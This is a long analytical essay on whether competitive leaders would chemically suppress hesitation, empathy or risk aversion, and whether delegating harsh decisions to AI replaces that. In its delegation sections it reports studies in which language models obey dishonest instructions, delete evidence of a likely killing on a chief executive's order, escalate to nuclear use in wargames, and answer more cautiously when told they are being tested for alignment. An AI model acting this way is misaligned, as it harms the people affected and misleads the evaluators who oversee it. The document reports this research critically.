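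Attacking often helped the winners, and a reckless or aggressive state might have attacked just as often. Johnson and colleagues argue that overconfidence works better because an overconfident state still avoids opponents that look much stronger. That is a reason to want slightly too much confidence, but a person can't easily dose a drug to produce a 60% error.

### Wargames and real wars

In a 2006 experiment by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and others, volunteers played the leaders of fictitious countries in a dispute over diamonds. More overconfident players were more likely to attack without provocation, but those who expected to do best tended to do worst.

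Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more, but the experimenters could not tell whether testosterone or some other sex difference was responsible. *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (McDermott, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reported more aggression among players with higher testosterone in a second crisis game. Nobody in that comparison took testosterone, so it is weak evidence of what a dose would do.

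Evidence from real wars is mixed on whether boldness helps states win. According to figures that Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman cite, states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and a majority since 1945. An attacker can choose the time and the target, so it should win more often than not if it judges its chances well. Some of these states may have had no better option than to gamble, but as a group they don't seem to have judged their chances well.

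The effect of a leader's own appetite for risk on who wins is less clear. *Why Leaders Fight*, by the political scientists Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, gives leaders risk scores mainly to explain who threatens or uses force, rather than who wins. Winston Churchill persuaded most of the British War Cabinet to fight on in 1940, but the University of Virginia, where Stam taught, reports that Churchill scored much lower than the dictators of his time.

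The dictators Churchill fought lost, but one war can't show that moderate risk-takers do better. Germany and Japan attacked the Soviet Union and the United States, whose factories could outproduce theirs, and a cautious ally of the Soviets and Americans would also have ended up on the winning side. But more cautious leaders in Germany and Japan might not have attacked those countries at all.

### Chief executives

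Researchers can't give executives a confidence test, so they look at how executives invest their own money. Chief executives often receive options to buy company shares at a fixed price. Selling once the price has risen is prudent, since their salaries and reputations already depend on the company. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says* explains that the usual method counts those who keep their options as overconfident. Some of them may know something good about the company that justifies their confidence.

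In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012) studied American companies from 1993 to 2003. Companies with overconfident CEOs took on riskier projects, spent more on innovation, and obtained more patents and citations for the same research budget, but only in innovative industries. The result held when the researchers excluded recently appointed CEOs, so innovative companies' tendency to hire confident people probably doesn't fully explain it.

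Companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share returns, but Hirshleifer and colleagues found no link between overconfidence and lower sales, return on assets or market value relative to assets. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, which covers an earlier period, 1980 to 1994, also found a link between overconfidence and patents, and the link was stronger in more competitive industries. One explanation is that employers learn more about a manager's ability from success in a tough market, so a manager who underrates the chance of failure has more reason to try to innovate there.

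Overconfident executives do worse when they buy other companies, and their purchase of a rival may benefit its sellers more than their own shareholders. A 2008 study by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found that investors reacted more negatively to acquisitions by overconfident executives, and other research links such executives to unprofitable mergers and overinvestment.

Boldness therefore seems useful when a company can run many experiments and survive the failures. The studies may also overstate its benefits, because they mostly cover large publicly traded companies and leave out founders whose gambles ruined their firms early on. A company can also earn patents without beating its rivals. None of these studies shows that an overconfident executive beats an equally able rival who judges accurately, let alone that making a cautious executive overconfident would help.

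### Petrov's doubt

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He doubted it because he expected a first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had not been certain. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

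Petrov's hesitation was partly a judgement about the evidence, and a drug that removed his feeling of doubt might also have removed his reason to look for a flaw. This risk is plausible for an officer on a night shift, because there are signs that modafinil can make tired people overrate their own performance. But Petrov's duty was to report, and he could not launch missiles. His superiors might also have waited, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war.

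His decision was also sound for a reason unrelated to its outcome. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, argue that when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, it is wise to err towards the less harmful one. Smoke alarms go off for burnt toast because missing a real fire would be far worse. Suppose that retaliating against an attack that never happened is 20 times as bad as waiting too long during a real one. Retaliation then makes sense only if the chance of a real attack is above about 95% (20 divided by 21).

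The same reasoning can favour suspicion. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's argument that states do better to overestimate their rivals' aggressive intentions and arm themselves than to trust their rivals and invite an attack. But launching a nuclear weapon unnecessarily is a far worse mistake than building an unnecessary tank. A government can reasonably make its alarms oversensitive as long as somebody checks each alarm before the government acts on it.

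People who are 95% sure are often wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO member and partner countries. They estimated the chances that statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 58% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. So they erred more by believing false statements than by rejecting true ones, which is the more dangerous error in a missile warning centre because it could mean believing a false alarm.

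Ninety-six percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced their overconfidence, an enhancement that works in the opposite direction from a drug that dulls doubt.

These were quick answers to a questionnaire, and officials would take more trouble over a real decision. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* describes an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. More hesitation would be a mistake for such people. But leaders in a crisis often have to rely on intuition, and some do so even when they have time to deliberate. Members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

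### Reading an opponent

Empathy can also help a leader win, or at least avoid losing, because it includes understanding what other people think and want as well as sharing their feelings. A leader who can't imagine how a crisis looks from the other side may threaten an opponent who was about to give way, or offer terms the opponent can't accept in public.

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of empathy with an enemy helping to resolve a conflict. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev would remove the missiles from Cuba unless the United States gave up its missiles in Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, disagreed. He thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy publicly offered not to invade, and the next day Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles. Robert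 McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later concluded from the crisis that one should empathise with one's enemy.

Thompson may have been only partly right, because Kennedy also secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey. But both concessions gave Khrushchev a way out, and neither would have occurred to someone who thought only about defeating him.

People can have this kind of empathy without feeling pity. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues compared negotiators who considered what the other side was thinking with those who considered what it was feeling. Thinking about the opponent's interests helped people find deals that weren't obvious and benefit from them. Sharing the opponent's feelings helped less, and sometimes led people to give up too much.

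A commander who lost his compassion but could still work out what an enemy feared might bargain as well as before, or better. He would have less reason to seek a settlement that spared the enemy's civilians, and he could use the same insight to find the threat that would hurt them most.

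## Handing ruthless decisions to AI instead of changing oneself

A leader who believes that ruthlessness wins doesn't have to become ruthless if another person or a machine will make the harsh decisions. The head of a company who can't bear to dismiss 500 people could tell an AI system to cut costs by a fifth and let it draw up the list. He would keep his sympathy and avoid the side effects of a drug that suppresses it. According to this substitution argument, powerful AI should reduce the pressure for emotional enhancement, because delegating harsh decisions achieves the same result.

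In the earlier example of two equal rivals, the drug's harm to its user lowered that rival's payoff by 10. If delegating harsh decisions to AI gave the same advantage but lowered the payoff by only 2, neither rival would need the drug. Both would still delegate, and each would end up with 48, compared with 40 if both took the drug and 50 if neither did anything. Delegating would leave the rivals better off than taking the drug, but not the people their decisions harmed.

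### Hiring someone to be selfish

People delegated unpleasant decisions to other people long before AI. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports an experiment in which some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Those who hired could pick an agent who would share little, so they never had to choose a mean split themselves. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

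The result may be different when people can choose whether to delegate. *Deciding to Delegate* (Ezquerra and Kujal, 2019) found that nearly half of participants kept the decision, and that they gave less than those who passed it to an agent. Selfish people may have little need for an agent, so the substitution argument applies mainly to people who want a selfish result but don't want to cause it themselves.

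Delegation can also protect people from punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, gave groups of four people 20 points to share. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first two players 9 each and the others 1 each. In some groups, the first player could instead leave the choice to the second. One of the two remaining players could then pay 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the others.

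First players lost 4.27 points on average when they chose the unfair split themselves, but only 1.31 when they left the choice to a second player who chose it. The second player then lost 3.96. When nobody could punish them, 17% of first players delegated, compared with 56% when somebody could. When people played the game ten times, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

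In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, the first player lost 2.98 points in punishment, compared with 4.64 for choosing that split directly. Delegating to the die therefore removed about 36% of the punishment, compared with about 69% for delegating to a person.

### Who gets the blame when a machine does it?

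An AI system can't be punished in the usual sense, any more than a die can, but it seems to make choices as a person does. Research on how people assign blame to AI gives mixed results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when something went morally wrong, people held a human more responsible if their teammate was an AI rather than another person. But in an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party gave instructions and another carried out a hack. When the instructions left some decisions open, participants put more blame on whoever did the hacking, whether human or AI.

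A principal who gives an AI vague orders may therefore escape some of the blame, but can't count on it. Attempts to shift blame can also backfire. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame?* that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision and blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more.

### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to test whether people who are honest themselves will let a machine cheat for them. In the first, 597 people each watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or through one of three kinds of machine.

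| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting the machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The table also covers a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, regardless of the kind of machine they had, and they were about as honest as those in the first study who had no choice.

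Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets a similar result to someone who writes a rule to report every 2 as a 6, but without having to spell out the lie. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that people have a moral compass but that delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore.

The dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings was fully honest, so random choices would have been honest about 14% of the time, roughly the share Köbis and colleagues found. But far more than a seventh of participants chose maximum profit, so they weren't just choosing at random. The stakes were also tiny (an honest participant could expect about 35 cents and a complete cheat got 60), so the study can't show how many people would use a dial to hide a fraud or approve an air strike.

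People asked machines to cheat about as much as they asked other people to. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no detectable difference between instructions for humans and for AI. In another game, participants reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. Vague instructions therefore seem to matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

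GPT-4 was much more likely than human agents to obey dishonest instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human agents followed fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time in the die-roll task, even though refusing could cost them a bonus, while GPT-4 followed them 93% of the time. In the tax game, the figures were 26% for human agents and 61% for GPT-4. If 20 out of 100 principals asked for complete cheating on die rolls, human agents would carry out about 8 of those requests and GPT-4 about 19. Replacing human agents with GPT-4 could therefore more than double total cheating even if no principal became less honest.

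Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well than telling the model, right after the principal's request, that it must not misreport die rolls under any circumstances. A developer can't write a specific ban for every possible misdeed in advance.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. Köbis and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about a shared risk. In their own study, after participants had tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

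### Whether newer models refuse

GPT-4 is long out of date, and some newer models refuse orders that others obey. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models the job of monitoring staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and told them to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and gone to meet the chief executive in the basement, where he wrote that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told each model that he had taken care of the employee "permanently" and ordered it to delete the man's messages.

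Each model went through the scenario ten times. GPT-5.2, o3 and two Claude models never obeyed, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. The other 12 models obeyed at least half the time, and the order succeeded in 105 of the 160 runs. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 obeyed all ten times, which suggests that developers can train models to refuse.

Even newer models are also better at resisting pressure from colleagues. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In one set of tests, a teammate repeatedly pushed for a dangerous shortcut. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted at least 93% of the time. Seven open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, averaged about 75%, with the weakest at 56%. Models also approved more unsafe actions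 in larger teams, where several teammates could press them at once. Pressure from a principal might work better than pressure from a teammate, because models generally learn to follow their principal's instructions.

Refusals may lead principals to switch models. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, principals could see how agents had reported past die rolls before choosing an agent. They preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A chief executive whose AI refuses to hide a crime could become more ruthless and delete the incriminating messages himself, but finding an AI that obeys would be easier. The substitution argument therefore holds as long as at least one capable model will do what the principal wants. If every capable model refuses, the principal has to do the task himself, find a willing person or give up.

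### AI leaders in simulated crises

Anyone who delegates a military crisis to an AI needs to know how the AI would handle it. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China conflict.

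In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. No model ever used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

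GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it mostly held back, and it lost all four games against the other models, which learned that they could safely escalate. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against the other models. Two of its attacks became all-out nuclear war because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

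A principal with a cautious AI might therefore feel pressure to replace it with a more aggressive one, much as a cautious leader might to take a drug. But aggression didn't always win. Claude escalated consistently, and it won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline but only two of six when there was one. Nuclear threats and attacks made opponents back down only 25% of the time.

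Payne suggests that the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If so, a leader could remove fear from a decision by letting an AI make it, without taking a drug. Payne also offers a simpler explanation, that the models learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

Other tests found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a country should do, including 76 crisis scenarios. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to the crisis questions. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, up to 22% of the time.

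These results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices in each, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use per choice would lead to nuclear use in nearly half the games. Payne's models were also playing to win, and some of their instructions included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Neither study shows what a current model would do in a real crisis, but a model that seems safe when answering one question may not stay safe through a long contest.

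Anyone who tests a model before handing it decisions may still not know how it will behave. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3, with all 20 models becoming less willing, when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as a test of alignment with human values. The chance of success influenced the answers of 17 models most without that sentence, whereas civilian casualties influenced 12 models most when it was included.

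### When the AI only advises

Advice from an AI could make a leader who keeps the final decision harsher or gentler. The simulations can't show which, because no human leader read the advice and decided what to do. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies change the decisions people make when using them.

Inconsistent advice could make it easier for a leader to do what he already wanted. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat or attack 20% of the time, a leader who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. He can then present that answer to his cabinet as the AI's advice.

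The wording of a question can also change the advice. One model, DeepSeek, recommended nuclear threats or attacks 8.3 percentage points more often when the question included added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues report that another study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A frightened leader who describes every crisis as a fight for survival may therefore get harsher advice than a calm one.

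AI advice could also make a leader less ruthless. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, which would be useful in an adviser to a leader too eager to fight. An AI could point out civilian casualties that a tired commander had overlooked. But the leader has to be willing to listen, and one who wants to feel less doubt may prefer a model that raises fewer objections.

### Giving the order

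Someone still has to tell the AI what to do, and how often they must do so affects how much restraint remains. Suppose a commander has an independent 5% chance of refusing each time he must approve a strike that an AI proposes. If he must approve 50 strikes one by one, he has only about an 8% chance of approving them all (0.95^50). If he makes a single decision on the whole campaign, the chance of approval rises to 95%, even though he is no more ruthless, because he has only one opportunity to refuse.

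Requiring a person to approve every action doesn't ensure that they feel responsible for it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated autonomous drone through ten dangerous situations. Some could choose among six actions, while others could choose only the one that a support system offered. Those with a single option felt less morally responsible if the drone crashed, but they did not consider the AI or its developer any more responsible. So giving commanders only one option to approve could weaken their scruples without the use of drugs.

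Speed could weaken them further. Payne cites a 2023 argument that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence by leaving leaders less time to decide. If two rivals' AI systems can each plan an attack in a minute, a leader who hesitates for ten minutes is at a disadvantage against one who approves immediately. The hesitant leader could let the AI act without his approval, approve plans in advance, or find a way to hesitate less, but only the last creates demand for a drug.

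Letting the AI act alone could also make threats more convincing. Payne cites experiments suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when automated systems back them, because humans have less control over whether to carry out the threats. A leader known to be soft-hearted could make a believable threat without changing his character. But he might be unable to stop the attack if the threat failed or the system made a mistake.

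### When the pressure returns

Delegating decisions to an AI most relieves the pressure on a person to change himself when he can set a broad goal in advance, the AI will pursue it ruthlessly, and he never has to approve or even see the individual harms. A company head who tells an AI to maximise profit is close to this position and has little reason to take a drug to suppress sympathy for people he will never hear about. Competitive pressure remains, because rivals can still compete by giving their AI systems more ruthless goals or fewer restrictions.

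People who hand ruthless decisions to an AI again face pressure to change themselves when the AI refuses or when a person must approve each serious act. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If two rivals have equally good AI advice and each must approve its own attacks, their willingness to give the order may be one of the few differences left between them. A drug that dulled doubt for an hour could then seem useful, even to someone who would never want a permanent change. Requiring human approval therefore keeps a check on AI, but it can also give the approver a reason to weaken that check by suppressing their own doubts.

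## Whether executives, officials and commanders would face the same pressure

A leader who must approve every serious act may want a drug that makes approval easier, but wanting it isn't enough to start an enhancement race. The table applies the five conditions for enhancement to spread to company heads, to heads of government and ministers, and to military commanders. It assumes that each has rivals with equally good AI.

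| Condition | Executives | Officials | Commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable means | Private doctors can supply stimulants, but no drug reliably removes doubt | The same drugs, often from an official doctor | The same drugs, under military medical rules |
| Real or believed advantage | Plausible where a company can survive many failed gambles | Looking resolute may win votes or concessions | Staying awake helps, but rashness can lose a battle |
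| Prize that depends on rank | Strong if one company takes the market | Strong in elections, mixed in diplomacy | Strong in war and in promotion |
| Suspicion that rivals use it | Likely, because rivals share staff and investors | Weak, because leaders hide their health | Weak for enemies, stronger for fellow officers |
| Weak detection or penalties | Almost no testing | Almost no testing of elected leaders | Regular testing, but not for every drug |

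Of the three groups, company heads are most like the cyclists. Hardly anyone tests them for drugs, and AI companies hire one another's staff, so a rumour about one founder's pills could soon reach the others. Heads of government know much less about each other's habits. Commanders have the least freedom to choose, so in a race their governments would more likely order them to use enhancements or run a medical programme, as East Germany did with its athletes.

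### How leading differs from racing

Cyclists could find out fairly quickly whether a drug worked. Suppose a drug raises a user's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 60%. The user would need about 190 contests to have an 80% chance of telling that effect apart from luck. A rider who races 80 days a year would reach that number in about two and a half seasons, but a prime minister may face three or four serious crises in a career, each against a different opponent.

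A leader would therefore have little evidence of whether another leader's drug use was worth copying, so a drug with a good reputation could spread among leaders even if it helped none of them.

Rivals' drug use is also harder to see than in sport. A clean cyclist could watch old rivals ride away from him on a climb, but a head of government sees only that an opponent decided quickly, which could be due to nerve, good intelligence, an AI system or desperation.

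The stakes are also far larger. By the rule for two equal rivals, someone who values first place in AI at $100 billion should be willing to give up as much as $1 billion to raise his chance of winning by one percentage point. A single dose on the day of a crisis might do his health little harm, whereas riders took EPO for years.

In a contest worth $100 billion, a drug that worsens a leader's judgement enough to lower the chance of winning by one percentage point causes an expected loss of $1 billion. High stakes therefore make even a weak drug's effects important, but they give leaders a reason to take it only if it helps on balance. Nobody knows whether any existing drug does that for the decisions leaders make.

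### Why the pressure might grow

Allan Dafoe expects competition to erode values most when rivals are closely matched. Rivals with equally good AI would stay closely matched, and if they believed the winner would take everything, small differences between their leaders would seem decisive. If AI systems also plan faster than leaders can think, a leader's hesitation becomes easier to notice and to blame.

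In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson attributes the success of limits on capitalism over recent centuries partly to weak selection between cultures. He thinks wealth, health and peace have left people unusually able to indulge moral preferences inherited from foragers. If he is right, leaders have kept their scruples partly because they faced little pressure to give them up, which is a reason to expect less restraint under fiercer competition. But his argument is about whole cultures over centuries, and a leader's career may be too short for the same process to matter.

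Boards and voters could speed up the spread of self-enhancement by choosing bold people. Suppose that 10 of 100 equally able candidates take a drug that makes them look calm, and that a board, without asking for a drug user, is three times as likely to pick any given user as any given non-user. The chance that the new chief executive is a user is then 25%.

Leaders would also find it hard to disprove a rumour, because governments have no agreed way to test one another's leaders as they can count one another's missiles by satellite. AI may widen this gap. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that AI systems might find it hard to deceive one another, because others could read their internal states directly. If so, two governments might one day be able to verify how aggressive each other's AI is, but not how aggressive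 the person instructing it is.

Some rich people already experiment on themselves. *Silicon Valley's longevity biohackers are engaged in a dangerous experiment* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes influencers and the ultra-rich swapping tips on living longer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil advises Subsense, a start-up that aims to link brains to computers with nanoparticles that people would snort. He told Oreskovic (2026), in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, that the ultimate goal is to "speed up the brain itself". These accounts show a willingness to try unproven things, which is one condition for a race to self-enhance. But nobody in them is trying to keep up with a rival who feels less pity, and neither a longer life nor a faster brain requires feeling less of it.

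### Can goodness compete?

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two ways competition can destroy what people value. In the first, everyone ends up worse off than necessary, as in an arms race. Everyone then has a reason to agree to stop, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

In the second, good values are themselves a handicap. Carlsmith doubts the common "strategy-stealing assumption" that someone with good aims can copy whatever strategy a ruthless rival uses and do something better with the winnings. A rival may be willing to lie and cheat where a decent person is not. Less reflective or cautious rivals may also gain an advantage, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards. His extreme case is the "locust", which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible,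 so no bargain can slow it down.

Carlsmith is writing about the very long term, after machines have replaced human labour, but his distinction is also useful for thinking about leaders. If two heads of government would both prefer to keep their doubts, a race between them is of the first kind, and both would gain from a treaty with mutual testing, but if one of them is glad to lose his pity, he has no reason to sign.

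Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures need a good deal of constraint on competition, but he finds the powers needed to impose it frightening. Restricting enhancement among leaders would raise a smaller version of this problem, because a body strong enough to test a president's blood and remove him could also remove a sober president whose policies it disliked.

One reader of the talk thought it about 80% likely that, in space, whoever reaches resources first will be able to defend them easily. On that estimate, locusts would destroy only about a fifth of the future's value on average, much less than Carlsmith seemed to fear. Similarly, on Earth, a leader can take an hour to think if the country's submarines would survive a surprise attack, but not if a first strike might destroy all its missiles. The same reader pointed out, however, that a race to launch the first probes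 could still put people who wanted to reflect at a disadvantage. Caution is less risky for people defending what they already have than for people competing for an unclaimed prize, and many people in AI see themselves as competing for one.

Millidge argues that competition produced kindness, because groups whose members cooperate defeat individuals who don't. He disagrees that competition erodes good values. When one strategy does very well, competitors also adapt to counter it, much as weaker parties form a coalition against anyone who is taking over. A leader known for having no pity might therefore unite his rivals against him.

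But Millidge says cooperation needs roughly equal power, gains from trade, communication, ways to catch cheats, and repeated dealings in which people remember how others behaved. A nuclear crisis meets few of these conditions, since the rivals may never deal with each other again. People have also mostly been kind to those who could help or hurt them, as the treatment of farm animals suggests.

### Why the pressure might stay weak

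The most practical reason for doubt is that the current drugs work poorly. In the laboratory, methylphenidate made people only slightly more willing to gamble, and a dose of testosterone had no detectable effect on risk-taking in 1,000 men. Doctors made a similar point in CBS News' *Hegseth's plan to screen military members for low testosterone raises concern* (2026), when the US military began to promote testosterone. The article's headline quotes the phrase "Not a performance drug". This reason for doubt would disappear if a better drug were developed, and AI is speeding up research in general.

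Leaders also depend on judgement more than athletes do. A cyclist's body does roughly the same thing for five hours, and more oxygen helps throughout. An executive makes a few important decisions, each needing a different mixture of boldness and care, so a drug that adds boldness to all of them will spoil some. In the knapsack experiment, stimulants made people work harder but lowered the quality of each move. Someone with a large staff to do the hard work would lose more from that than they gained.

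A leader's staff can supply qualities he lacks. A timid head of government can appoint a bold defence minister and listen to him on some days and not on others, a choice no pill would give him. Advisers may also notice if a leader begins to behave strangely. They are a weaker check when he can dismiss them, and weaker still if he prefers to consult an AI that agrees with him.

AI could remove the most common reason for taking stimulants, which is to stay awake. If a system monitors the front overnight and prepares three plans by morning, the commander can sleep. If fewer leaders took stimulants to stay awake, fewer would become bolder as an unintended side effect.

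The weakness of the drugs and the value of judgement seem the most convincing of these reasons today, but they will deter only leaders who know how weak the drugs are.

### Hesitation, empathy and risk aversion

The three parts of restraint would not disappear together, because leaders have different reasons to remove each and different ways to do it.

Hesitation is the trait leaders would most likely try to reduce. Other people can see it, it delays decisions, and stimulants at least make people feel more ready to act. The incentive is strongest where whoever acts first wins, as in a missile crisis or a race to release a product that locks customers in. Approving plans in advance or letting an AI act would also save time, and more predictably than a drug, but nobody would then stop to check whether an alarm was false.

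Empathy is harder to remove chemically. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues reported that 1,000 mg of paracetamol, an ordinary headache dose, made students feel somewhat less distress at other people's pain. Millions of people take paracetamol without becoming ruthless, so the effect can't be large. Leaders also have less reason to want such a drug, since it might blunt their understanding of an opponent along with their sympathy. They can usually avoid the people they would pity, as when an executive sends someone else to announce redundancies. A commander who watches each strike on a screen and must approve the next one cannot avoid them, so he has the strongest motive of the three to take such a drug.

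Risk aversion is the easiest part to change with money. A board that wants a bolder chief executive can offer share options, which pay a lot if the company's value rises sharply and nothing if it falls, and promise a generous payment if he is dismissed. Suppose an executive must choose between a safe plan that adds £10 million to the company's value and a gamble with equal chances of adding £40 million or losing £30 million. The gamble is worth £5 million to the company on average. If he receives 1% of any gain and bears none of the loss, the gamble is worth £200,000 to him on average and the safe plan £100,000. The board has given him a reason to choose the gamble without changing his feelings, but that choice leaves the company £5 million worse off on average than the safe plan would.

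Politicians' incentives can do the same. A president who expects to lose office or go to prison if a war ends in a draw may rationally gamble on victory.

### Screening the people who handle nuclear weapons

The most thorough checks on character apply to people who carry out orders. The US Personnel Reliability Program covers those who work with nuclear weapons, their command systems and the special nuclear material inside them. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), the program assesses their mental stability, alertness, technical competence and reliability. No test can prove that someone is reliable, so the armed forces screen people first, then require supervisors and coworkers to keep watching them.

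The nuclear personnel reliability programme does not cover the president, who alone can order a nuclear attack. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) applies to bodies such as the military departments and the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) makes compliance compulsory in that service. The president belongs to none of these bodies and needs no certificate. Staff who serve the president go through a similar suitability check, according to ClearanceJobs' *Yankee White Clearances Reexamined* (2025), so the government vets them more formally than it vets the president.

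There is little direct evidence of how well the programme works, because nobody has compared screened crews with unscreened ones, but it has missed some problems. In 2014 the Air Force found, during a drug investigation, that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom, a base in Montana, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about it. These officers had passed the screening, yet they still felt pressure to compete. A score of 90% was enough to pass the tests, but they believed they needed perfect marks for promotion.

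Two-person rules require a second authorised person for any critical act, such as turning the keys to launch a missile. If each of two officers had an independent one in 1,000 chance of acting wrongly, the chance that both did would be one in a million. This calculation doesn't hold if both have taken the same drug, seen the same false alarm or received the same order. No American crew has launched a nuclear missile without authority, but locks and codes have also helped prevent it.

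The rule doesn't give anyone a veto over the president. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

### Tests, disclosure and removal

Drug testing can reduce drug use among people who have to submit to it. The US armed forces began large-scale testing in the early 1980s, and the share of service members who reported using illegal drugs in the past month fell from about 28% in 1980 to about 3% in 1992. Drug use also fell among civilians, so testing can't explain the whole decline.

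Drug tests also cover only some drugs. In 2016 investigators found that airmen at a nuclear missile base in Wyoming had been taking LSD off duty. The military had dropped LSD from its routine tests ten years earlier because so few people tested positive. Standard American workplace tests screen for amphetamine but not modafinil or testosterone, and a positive result usually doesn't count against someone with a prescription.

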